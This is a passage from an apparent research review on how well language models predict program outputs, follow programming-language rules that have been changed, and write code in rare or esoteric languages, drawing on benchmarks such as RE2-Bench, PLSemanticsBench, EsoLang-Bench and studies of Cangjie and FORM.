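They also ran a small side experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on 12 difficult programs with long runs. In half the attempts, the prompt included a correct statement about the loop, such as the rule that links each value to the one before. This barely helped. When the model gave only the output, it got 26 of 36 attempts right with the statement and 24 without it. When it also had to explain itself, it got 24 right either way. In some of the explanations, the model restated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic, keeping track of values, or copying.

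Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, examined far more failures. They tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 427 programs. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and 263 were medium or hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five extreme ones (such as a string of 100 pairs of brackets) and two invalid ones. The models scored between 85% and 98%, depending on the model, programs and kind of input. Together they made 503 errors on the ordinary inputs and 921 on the extreme ones.

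The researchers then read the reasoning behind every wrong answer to find the first mistake and its cause. Nearly half of the errors on valid inputs were mistakes in computation. Gemini, for example, calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9, and counted 96 items in a list of 100. In another 8%, a model reached the right output but miscopied it, as when Gemini turned `aaayyyaba` into `aaayyyaab`. Errors about which way a branch or loop would go made up only 6%, and misunderstandings of Python's built-in functions 4%. Using an external tool corrected 58% of the computation errors.

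Most of these errors look like slips, but a few fit the other account. In one, Claude correctly worked out the even-numbered terms of a list up to the 28th, then abandoned the procedure and made up large numbers for the rest. In another, it applied a wrong rule, taking `range(-11, 0, -1)` to count up from -11 to -1. A loop over that range never runs, because it starts below 0 and counts down.

If slips explain most failures on long runs, familiarity with the program shouldn't matter much. The checkpoint cases offer a rough test, because every model has surely seen many versions of the textbook algorithms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.5% on the textbook algorithms and 80.7% on the Python contest programs, while Qwen3.8-27B did worse on the textbook algorithms (30.0%) than on the contest programs (43.4%). The two groups may differ in difficulty, but these scores don't suggest that unfamiliar code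 was the main problem.

### Code from real projects

Contest programs are mostly self-contained, while functions in working software call other functions, depend on libraries and pass large objects around. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of the 120 questions about the NetworkX routine in the checkpoint cases right, and no other model or setting got any right.

*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* introduced RE2-Bench, a set of 1,101 problems, 195 of them from real projects. The researchers rated problems on nine measures of complexity, such as how deeply the code is nested and how many calls it makes to outside libraries, and kept only those that were clearly easy (946) or clearly hard (155). Most of the easy problems came from CRUXEval, and 129 of the hard ones came from real projects. They tested six models on 155 problems of each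 kind. On average, the models predicted the output correctly for 78.5% of the easy problems and 36.3% of the hard ones. When they had to find the input that led to a given output, they succeeded on 77.7% of the easy problems and 26.2% of the hard ones.

Reasoning models did better than traditional ones on the hard problems, but still got most of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 43% of the outputs correctly, DeepSeek-R1 41% and o4-mini 38%. Among the traditional models, which had the same instructions to go step by step, GPT-4.1 predicted 37%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 35% and DeepSeek-Coder-33B 25%. On average, the reasoning models led by about 8 points. DeepSeek-R1 was 15 points ahead of DeepSeek-Coder-33B on these problems, compared with 61 points on the mutated list functions.

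Part of the drop comes from the answer format, because a model often had to fill in every field of a large object, and one wrong field made the whole answer wrong. With partial credit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% on the hard outputs instead of 43%. The format or the scoring may also have lowered scores on the easy problems, where the reasoning models got only 84% to 86%, although such models usually get close to 100% on CRUXEval functions.

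Newer models show a similar drop. In a later version of the study, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 78% of outputs on simpler code and 44% on complex code when the prompt didn't ask it to show its steps. On questions about the program's loops, it scored 54% on simpler code and 26% on complex code. One failure involved a function from SymPy, an algebra library, that returns `nan` ("not a number") if either input is `nan`. Given `nan` and 5, Gemini 3 Pro assumed that `nan` was a finite number, skipped the part of the condition that checks for it, and predicted that the function would return nothing. The run was short, so the failure didn't come from small errors adding up.

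RE2-Bench can't show which feature of real code causes models to make errors, because its hard problems tend to be more complex in most respects. In the later version, models were less likely to succeed as any of the nine complexity measures rose. But one of these, cyclomatic complexity, which reflects the number of separate paths through the code, had no consistent relationship with errors in the checkpoint cases. Some of the correlations in RE2-Bench may reflect only the difference between CRUXEval functions and real projects.

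*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves closer to real software by using code spread over several files. It hid the expected values in tests from 14 Python projects and asked seven models to supply them, giving 858 questions in total. When the prompt contained the files that the test runs, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 69.1%. When a search program chose the files instead, it scored 58.5%. Scoring was strict, as in RE2-Bench, so a model that answered `abc` instead of the string `'abc'` got no credit. Between half and five-sixths of the failures examined were genuinely wrong values, depending on the model.

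Wang and colleagues also used an AI tool to change the inputs in the tests and correct the expected values. With the relevant files in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 4.1 points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 7.8. They take this as evidence that models partly rely on memorisation, but the tool was meant to design more complex tests, with edge cases and different types of data, so the new tests may have been harder. Memorisation should also matter more when the prompt leaves out relevant files, since the model then has less code to reason from. Yet the drops were smaller, at 1.3 and 2.5 points, when the search program chose the files.

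### Right outputs with wrong steps

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, models predicted a program's final output more accurately than the values of its variables halfway through a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.0% on the final output and 65.5% on the intermediate values, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.2% and 16.5%. A model that executes a loop pass by pass reaches the intermediate values first, so it should find them at least as easy as the final output. The need to give several values at once explains some of the gap. But a model that recognises what a program is for can also sometimes work out the output without executing every step, and this won't give it the intermediate values. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark with questions about intermediate values, also found models that gave correct outputs without reasoning correctly about the states in between.

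*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* (ICSE 2026) proposed CES, a test that checks the steps as well as the output. A model simulates a program by predicting the values of its variables during a run. The simulation counts as coherent if it obeys the basic logic of execution, even if some values are wrong. For example, a simulation that reached the right output despite an earlier error would be suspicious. Across 16 models, three of them reasoning models, 81% of simulations of HumanEval programs were coherent, but only 47% of those led to the right output.

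We'd expect a model that follows a general procedure but sometimes slips to produce coherent simulations with wrong outputs. Incoherent simulations are harder to explain this way, because they were most common in strong models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 and mostly came from natural-language shortcuts. In the study by Abdollahi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 got 95% of the ordinary HumanEval+ inputs right, but they only read the reasoning behind wrong answers, so they would have missed any right answers that came from shortcuts. The CES researchers also checked how consistently each model reasoned across different tests of the same program, and rated this consistency as random in 49% of cases and weak in 45%.

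Researchers can also look beyond outputs by asking models about the path a run takes. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) built DexBench, which has 445 pairs of questions. In each pair, the model must first say which lines run on a given input, then change the input so that the program reaches a branch it had missed. In the binary search function from earlier, a search for 5 in `[1, 3, 5]` never reaches the line `hi = mid - 1`, but a search for 1 does.

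The table shows results for 5 of the 13 models on the 298 pairs based on CRUXEval functions. The last column is the product of the first two scores, which is how often a model would get both questions right if success on one were independent of success on the other.

| Model | Lines that run | Changed input | Both right | Both right, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
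| GPT-5 mini | 89.9 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 72.1 | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 20.1 | 50.7 | 11.4 | 10.2 |

QwQ-32B, which predicted the outputs of 98% of Yang and colleagues' random programs, named the right lines for only 20% of these functions. Qwen2.5-32B, a traditional model of the same size, did better. This fits the trained-task reading, since a model that has practised predicting outputs may not have practised listing lines. But the answer format may explain much of the result. An answer counted only if it listed exactly the right lines, and when QwQ-32B had five attempts, it got at least one right for 53% of the functions. Among the strongest models, many errors on this question came from misreading the instructions, skipping lines of code or giving no answer.

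On PythonSaga, a collection of more complicated programs, Claude Sonnet 4 found an input that reached the chosen branch 92% of the time but listed the executed lines correctly only 60% of the time. Finding an input can be easier because any input that reaches the branch will do, whereas listing the lines requires following the whole run.

Hasanov and colleagues argue that getting both questions right is a better sign that a model understands how a program runs. But if a model understood some programs and not others, it should answer the two questions correctly on the same programs, so it should get both right much more often than the rate in the last column. Gemini 2.5 Flash could have got both right for up to 67% of the functions, but it did so for 51%, close to the 49% we'd expect if the two skills were unrelated.

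## Can models follow a language whose rules have been changed?

In the tests so far, every symbol in a program had its usual meaning, and a model could draw on a large amount of training code in which `+` adds and `<` means "less than". But a prompt can state new rules, for example that `+` means subtraction. The general-procedure reading predicts that a model will follow the new rules, while the other two readings predict that it will go back to the usual meanings.

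### Counterfactual tasks

The method goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023). They treat the right answer to a problem as depending on both the input and a "world", the background conditions that people normally leave unstated. Addition is normally in base 10, and list positions in Python start at 0. A counterfactual task keeps the general procedure but changes one of these conditions. One of their 11 tasks used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that positions start at 1. In ThonPy, `[7, 8, 9][1]` is 7 rather than 8.

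A model might fail such a task because it overlooked or misunderstood the new condition. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked much easier questions under the same instructions, such as picking one item from a list. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary ones. So did GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2, though most of their scores were better than chance. The models did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests that a condition's familiarity mattered more than its similarity to the usual one.

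However, a lower score on a counterfactual task can have a narrower cause. Models had done badly on puzzles about letter sequences in a scrambled alphabet, but *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that they had trouble counting positions in the alphabet rather than trouble with analogies. A good test therefore needs to change the rules without making the problem harder in other ways.

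### A small language with its rules in the prompt

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a whole programming language in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a reduced form of C with whole numbers, assignments, conditionals and `while` loops, but no functions or lists. The prompt contains the language's complete rules in a formal notation, followed by a program, and the model must give the final value of every variable. The researchers tested 11 models, seven of them reasoning models.

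The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. The small-step notation has 78 rules, each for one tiny step. Adding two expressions takes three of them: one to work out the left side, one to work out the right side, and one to add the results. The last of these looks like this:

```
        v3 = v1 + v2
---------------------------
  <v1 + v2, σ, χ>  →  v3
```

The part below the line gives the step, and the part above gives the condition for taking it. σ stands for the current values of the variables, and χ for the loops that are running. The other notation, which comes from the K framework, a tool for defining programming languages, has 36 broader rules and only one for addition: `I1 + I2 => I1 +Int I2`, where `+Int` is ordinary integer addition.

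They then changed the language in two ways. In one version, operators swap meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". In the other, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords such as `while`, so a model can work out what they mean only from the supplied rules.

Like Wu and colleagues, the researchers checked that the models could understand the new conditions. They gave each model a rule and five descriptions in plain English, or a description and five rules, and asked it to pick the match. Most models were close to perfect, even on the swapped rules. So when models failed the main task, it was probably not because they could not read the notation.

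### A short loop under swapped operators

Here is a simplified version of a loop from the study, written for the swapped rules:

```c
n = 1;
while (n > 5) {
    n = (n - 1);
}
```

Under these rules, `>` means "less than" and `-` means "plus". The loop starts with `n` at 1, which is less than 5, so it adds 1 and continues until `n` reaches 5. A model that goes back to the usual meaning of either symbol gets a different result:

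| Reading of `>` | Reading of `-` | Final value of `n` |
|---|---|---|
| "less than" (new) | plus (new) | 5 |
| "greater than" (usual) | minus (usual) | 1 |
| "greater than" (usual) | plus (new) | 1 |
| "less than" (new) | minus (usual) | none, as the loop never ends |

Under the usual rules, the same loop written with `<` and `+` would also count from 1 to 5. Rewriting programs in this way keeps the values and the number of steps the same, so lower scores can't be due to harder arithmetic. It isn't entirely clear that the researchers did this. The first version of the study, *PLSemanticsBench* by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), pairs the swapped rules with a transformed program, while the 2026 version states at one point that the programs stay identical. The prompt supports the first version, since its solved example has a slot for whichever symbol means addition and adds 10 and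 23 to get 33.

### Results on short programs

The researchers adapted 162 short programs (median length 19 lines) by hand from published coding problems. The table gives the percentage of programs for which each model got every variable right. GPT-4o-mini is a traditional model, prompted here to show its steps.

| Model | K, usual | K, swapped | K, unknown symbols | Small-step, usual | Small-step, swapped | Small-step, unknown symbols |
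|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's reasoning | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The researchers counted malformed answers as wrong, but formatting is unlikely to explain the drops, because the same reasoning models had almost no trouble with the format under the usual rules. Chance variation can't explain them either, because the standard deviation of each reasoning model's score over three runs was at most 5.2 points.

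With the operators swapped, o3-mini's score fell from 100% to 41% in the K notation and to 63% in the small-step notation. QwQ-32B's score fell from 98% to 71% in K and to 7% in small-step. Both models had scored close to 100% on Yang and colleagues' mutated Python functions, but they scored much lower here, where the rules conflicted with what they had learned. GPT-5 mini lost about 20 points in each notation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most three points, or about five programs.

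Writing out their steps raised the traditional models' scores by more than 30 points under the usual rules, but it didn't help when the operators were swapped. The models then got between 2% and 8% of the programs right, with or without written steps.

### Interference from learned meanings

Swapping operators hurt o3-mini more than introducing unknown symbols. In the K notation, it lost 59 points with swapped operators and 16 with unknown symbols. In the small-step notation, it lost 37 and 5. Both changes require a model to look up what each symbol means, and the unknown symbols replace the keywords as well, so looking up meanings is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The difference is that the model already has a meaning for a swapped `+` but not for an unfamiliar letter. Thimmaiah and colleagues inspected failures under the swapped rules and found that the main cause was models not using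 the new meanings of well-known operators.

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, call this failure "semantic override" and built a set of 30 problems in logic and circuit design to test for it. Semantic override closely resembles reversion, in which a model shown a mutated function answers as if it were the original, but it involves the familiar meaning of a single symbol rather than a whole function.

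QwQ-32B's results suggest that it can use new meanings but doesn't apply them consistently. It solved 71% of the swapped programs with one notation and 7% with the other, although the programs and the new meanings were the same. In another task, the model had to list the rules needed to execute a single statement, given the variables' values. In the small-step notation, it got 49% of these lists right under the usual rules and 44% under the swapped ones. So it could find the relevant rules almost as well after the swap, but it mostly didn't use them when it had to work out a program's result.

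The small-step notation may have made this harder for QwQ-32B. In the swapped rule for `+`, the minus sign above the line still means ordinary subtraction, although `-` in the program now means addition. The K notation avoids this double meaning by using separate symbols for mathematical operations, such as `+Int`. But the double meaning can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini did better with the small-step notation.

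A follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, seems at first to contradict the finding that swapping operators does more harm than using unknown symbols. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models that anyone can download only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it would break. On the human-written programs, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with unknown symbols.

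The test's design limits how much swapping can lower a model's score. One-sixth of the programs are valid, and the rest are split equally among five errors: dividing by zero, taking a remainder by zero, using an undeclared variable, and putting `break` or `continue` outside a loop. Swapping changes the key symbol in only the first of these. Division by zero appears as `3045 * 0`, which looks like ordinary multiplication to a model that keeps the usual meaning of `*`. A model that missed every such case would lose 16.7 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points, and their accuracy on division by zero fell. Even these models may therefore have ignored the swap in most of the cases where it mattered. Unknown symbols, by contrast, also hide `break` and `continue`.

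One of those three models, the Qwen 32B model trained on R1's reasoning, still had more trouble with swapping than with unknown symbols. Swapping lowered its score by 22 points in the K notation and 27 in the small-step notation, while unknown symbols lowered it by 1 and 10.

### Longer programs and complete traces

PLSemanticsBench also has two other sets of 165 programs each. A model translated the first set from C++ contest solutions, and these programs have a median length of 106 lines. The second set, with a median length of 794 lines, comes from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, usually to test compilers. This fuzzer picks assignments, loops and conditionals at random, nests them 5 to 10 levels deep, and gives each loop its own counter so that the loop will almost certainly end. Thimmaiah and colleagues ran only three of the strongest models on these two sets.

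| Programs and model | K, usual | K, swapped | K, unknown symbols | Small-step, usual | Small-step, swapped | Small-step, unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, QwQ-32B | 83 | 31 | 61 | 82 | 4 | 63 |
| Translated, GPT-5 mini | 96 | 76 | 86 | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| Translated, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 85 | 91 | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Fuzzer, QwQ-32B | 16 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Fuzzer, GPT-5 mini | 51 | 14 | 23 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
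| Fuzzer, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 26 | 49 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with swapped operators in short programs, but its score on the fuzzer's programs in the K notation fell from 69% to 26% when the operators were swapped. This drop was much larger than on the translated programs, and longer runs can't explain the difference because both sets run for about the same number of steps (medians of 190 and 180). The fuzzer's programs do have far more code, with deeper nesting and longer expressions, so there are more places to misread a symbol.

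The random programs also have no purpose. The human-written programs come from well-known collections such as HumanEval and LeetCode, and do things like adding up the even numbers in a range. If the researchers rewrote these programs to suit the swapped rules, the correct results stayed the same. A model might then recognise a program despite the swapped symbols and work out what it was meant to do. The researchers replaced meaningful variable names with random ones, which makes recognition harder but not impossible. Recognition may partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 97% and 98%, but it doesn't help with random programs.

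In another task, a model had to write a complete trace of a program, listing every rule it applied and the values of all the variables after each one. A single mistake made the whole trace wrong. The best score on the human-written programs was 35%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in the small-step notation with both swapped operators and unknown symbols. It scored 32% under the usual rules, so the task was hard for it even without the changes. The changes did matter for o3-mini, at least in the K notation, where swapping operators lowered its score from 19% to 3%.

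*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) similarly requires a model to justify an output with a derivation, in which each step follows from a supplied rule. A correct derivation would be much better evidence that the model had used the rules in the prompt than a correct final value would be.

### Do these failures mean that models can't execute code?

The failures are evidence that o3-mini and QwQ-32B lack a procedure that works under any stated rules, but the models may still have a reliable one for ordinary code. Knowing what `<` usually means helps a model when a mutation changes `<=` to `<`, because the operator keeps its usual meaning, but leads to wrong answers when the operators swap meanings.

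This limitation can matter in ordinary code too. Python lets a programmer define what `+` does for a new type of object. Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which `+` subtracts, so adding objects holding 10 and 3 produces one holding 7. They didn't test models on such programs, in which the code itself defines the new meaning and Python's rules stay the same.

One reply is that people make the same kind of mistake. Someone asked to read `+` as minus for several pages would probably slip, even if they understood the instruction. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people can still adapt to new conditions given enough time to think and revise.

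Occasional slips in applying the new rules might explain GPT-5 mini's results, but QwQ-32B's 7% looks more like the result of ignoring the rules. Under the swapped small-step rules, QwQ-32B got 38% of individual variables right on average. That is no better than the best of the traditional models, which got between 28% and 38% right but almost never solved a swapped program. Some variables are easy whatever the operators mean, for example because the program only assigns them a fixed number.

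The prompt may also have made the new rules easy to overlook. Models were told to use only the supplied rules and assume they were correct, but not that familiar operators had new meanings. They had to notice this among dozens of rules or from the solved example. The multiple-choice check doesn't show whether they would notice it unaided, because it pointed them to individual rules. In Spiess and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-5.2 that code might cause an error raised its score on cases with errors by 66 points. A one-sentence warning about swapped operators could also raise scores, and testing it would help distinguish failing to notice the new rules from failing to follow them.

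Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no such warning on short programs, which is strong evidence that reasoning models don't inevitably fail at this. All the models in PLSemanticsBench date from 2025 or earlier, when models were improving quickly. On swapped programs in the K notation, OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 41%, and its GPT-5 mini, released that August, scored 79%. Models from late 2026 may well do better, both on the fuzzer's programs and on the short ones.

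## Can models write programs in languages they have rarely seen?

Writing a program requires a model to choose the steps itself and express them in the language, whereas predicting an output only requires it to follow a program someone else has written. Models write Python very well, but they have trained on enormous amounts of it, so several groups of researchers have tested them on languages with little published code. These languages usually look unfamiliar too, unlike the altered C in PLSemanticsBench.

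### Eighty problems in five esoteric languages

An esoteric language is a programming language designed as a joke, a puzzle or an experiment, not for practical use. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems in five such languages. The problems fall into four tiers of 20, from Easy (e.g. adding two integers) to Extra-Hard (e.g. finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list). Each prompt included documentation for the language, and a program had to print exactly the right output for six inputs.

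The table gives the best score by any model in each language and the number of GitHub repositories tagged with the language's name. Python has 684,596 such repositories.

| Language | What a program consists of | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight one-character commands that act on a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
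| Befunge-98 | one-character commands on a grid, followed in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | dialogue between characters in a play | 11 | 2.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 80 (11.2%) at its highest reasoning effort, with up to five rounds of correction. In each round, the model was given its program's output alongside the expected output. No model solved a problem above the Easy tier in any of the five rarely seen languages.

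Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain at 0.8 percentage points, but the scores in their table work out to a gain of about 0.25, from 26 to 31 correct answers out of 2,000. An appendix lists the examples as problems from the test itself, such as printing "Hello World", although they write elsewhere that the examples revealed no solutions. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3.8% just by copying them, yet 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language scored lower. In that case, something other than an inability to work out programs was keeping scores low.

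### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

Brainfuck has no variables, only cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` change the current cell by 1, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Code between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is 0. Here is a program that adds two one-digit numbers:

```
,>,<[->+<]++++++[->--------<]>.
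```

On the input `23`, it runs as follows:

| Code | Effect | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,>,<` | reads "2" and "3", whose character codes are 50 and 51 | 50 | 51 |
| `[->+<]` | moves the contents of cell 0 into cell 1 | 0 | 101 |
| `++++++` | sets up a counter | 6 | 101 |
| `[->--------<]` | subtracts 8 from cell 1 six times | 0 | 53 |
| `>.` | prints the character with code 53, which is "5" | 0 | 53 |

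This program fails even on 5 and 7, because the answer has two digits. The benchmark tests this problem with inputs such as `-50 -25` and `999 1`, so a correct program must also read minus signs, store numbers too big for one cell, and print the result digit by digit. In Python the task takes one line. Sharma and Chopra rate the problem Easy because they assigned tiers by how complex the algorithm is, whatever the language.

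### Are these languages too rare or too hard?

Sharma and Chopra describe the languages as both rare and hard by design, but attribute the low scores mainly to rarity. Part of their evidence is the kinds of error GPT-5.4 made. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of its errors were syntax errors, where the interpreter rejects a program before running it. Logic errors, where the program runs but prints the wrong thing, made up 35% to 60%. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of attempts failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra infer that models have learned the syntax of the two less rare languages but not of the three rarest.

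Brainfuck has almost no syntax. Its interpreter ignores any character that isn't a command, and the only rule is that brackets must match, which a model could satisfy with very little knowledge of the language. Whitespace is easier to get wrong because models kept adding visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when told not to. Sharma and Chopra say in one place that the language ignores visible characters and in another that their interpreter rejects them. Such an answer would probably fail either way, because even if the letters are ignored, the spaces between the words count as commands.

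The repository counts don't fit the rarity account well either. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet it was the only language in which no model solved any problems. But these counts are rough. According to Esolang, a wiki about esoteric languages, Brainfuck and Befunge are probably the most popular of them. Their popularity would support the rarity account, but it also makes Brainfuck a questionable example of a language that models have hardly seen. An assignment at Brown University asks students to find an esoteric language that AI can't already write well, and warns that so much Brainfuck code exists that choosing it would make the exercise trivial.

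In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra reply to the objection that the tasks may be too hard. They note that AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new algorithms, and that models write good code in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. This shows, as the Python scores already had, that the models can handle the problems, but the languages themselves could still be too hard. They acknowledge that proving rarity is the cause would take a controlled experiment, for instance with an invented language.

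The paper also reports no human baseline. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation and checked them with the interpreter, so the tasks are feasible. Nobody knows how many an ordinary programmer would solve in one attempt without running any code.

An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* included a stronger claim, that high scores in ordinary languages increasingly reflect memorisation rather than genuine reasoning. The May 2026 revision dropped this claim from the abstract. A model's failure to add numbers in Brainfuck is poor evidence that it relies on memorisation in Python, because a model could reason well in Python and still lack skill in Brainfuck.

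### Rare languages with ordinary designs

A rare language with a conventional design would separate the two causes better. Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024, nearly fits that description. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie and tested three models with different kinds of help. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

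| Model | No help | Up to five searches of the documentation | Documentation and compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

Rarity matters here, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max could write almost nothing in Cangjie from memory. But documentation alone raised all three models' scores to between 47% and 66%, whereas no model in EsoLang-Bench scored above 9% even with documentation and examples. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and HumanEval problems are very well known, but the gap is large enough that the strangeness of the esoteric languages probably explains much of it.

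The models' main gap was factual knowledge of Cangjie. With documentation and a compiler, 89% to 95% of the programs that compiled were also correct, so a model that got the language right usually got the algorithm right too. This was partly because the models could run code. When Qwen3-Max couldn't, its score fell from 73.5% to 53.5%. The models also did far better when the prompt already contained some Cangjie. When asked to repair a faulty program, they succeeded 56% to 66% of the time without other help.

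Solved examples can also help if they are close enough to the problem. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, had models solve problems in unusual languages, checked the solutions by hand, and put the correct ones into later prompts. This raised accuracy from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy, two languages based on Python. Sharma and Chopra argue that the examples worked because they let models draw on what they knew of Python, which they can't do in Brainfuck. That may be right, but these examples were also chosen to resemble each problem, whereas EsoLang-Bench used the same three beginners' programs every time.

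FORM, a language from the 1980s that particle physicists use to manipulate very long algebraic expressions, is a harder case because its conventions differ from those of mainstream languages. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) found that models without documentation wrote no programs that ran on two sets of tasks. On a third set, closer to general algebra, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 7, 8 and 9 of the 22 tasks that had a definite answer, also without documentation. These models must have learned some FORM in training, which contradicts Chargeishvili's description of it as a "zero-shot language", based on the first two sets.

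Chargeishvili then put the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide into the prompt. On 44 tasks from a FORM tutorial, GLM-5.3 now wrote 24 programs that ran, but it solved only 8 of the 41 tasks with a checkable answer. Many of the programs that ran gave wrong results, so counting them all as successes would have badly overstated what GLM-5.3 could do in FORM. In Cangjie, nearly every program that compiled was correct.

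He also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,633 FORM examples. Before training, it solved none of 664 fully specified computations. Afterwards it solved 97.7%, compared with 75.5% for the best large model with documentation. More than half of the training examples were computations of this kind. On the tutorial tasks, the trained model got 6 of 41 right, no better than the large models. The 97.7% therefore does not show that the model had mastered FORM, and under the trained-task reading, high scores on output prediction have the same limitation.

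### When models can run code

Three months after EsoLang-Bench first appeared, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents (models that can edit files and run commands) on the same problems. It left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter was slow. The agents could test programs as often as they liked and submit three attempts per problem. After each submission, they learned only how many of six hidden tests the program had passed. The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved.

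| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 at first scored at most 11.2%, but later reached nearly 100% on the same problems in the same languages. The earlier scores therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit on what the model could do in an unfamiliar language.

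These scores are also evidence against rarity as the main explanation. Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages, yet every agent except Kimi K2.5 got its lowest or joint lowest score there. Every agent did best in Whitespace, where no model had solved any problems before. Apart from its invisible characters, Whitespace is a fairly ordinary language with commands for adding, storing and jumping. Opus 4.6 began by writing an 84-line Python tool that turned readable commands into spaces and tabs.

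Opus 4.6 came to a similar method in Brainfuck by trial and error. It wrote the first three programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and the result, 24,500 characters long, passed every test. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. A simplified piece of such a generator might look like this:

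```python
def add_into(source, target):
    go_to(source); emit("[-")
    go_to(target); emit("+")
    go_to(source); emit("]")
```

`go_to` keeps track of the current cell and outputs the number of `>` or `<` symbols needed to reach another. For cells 0 and 1, the function produces `[->+<]`, the same loop as in the adding program above. For cells 3 and 40, it produces the longer version, so nobody has to count arrows. The agent can then name cells, reuse the function in later problems, and fix a mistake once instead of searching for it in thousands of symbols.

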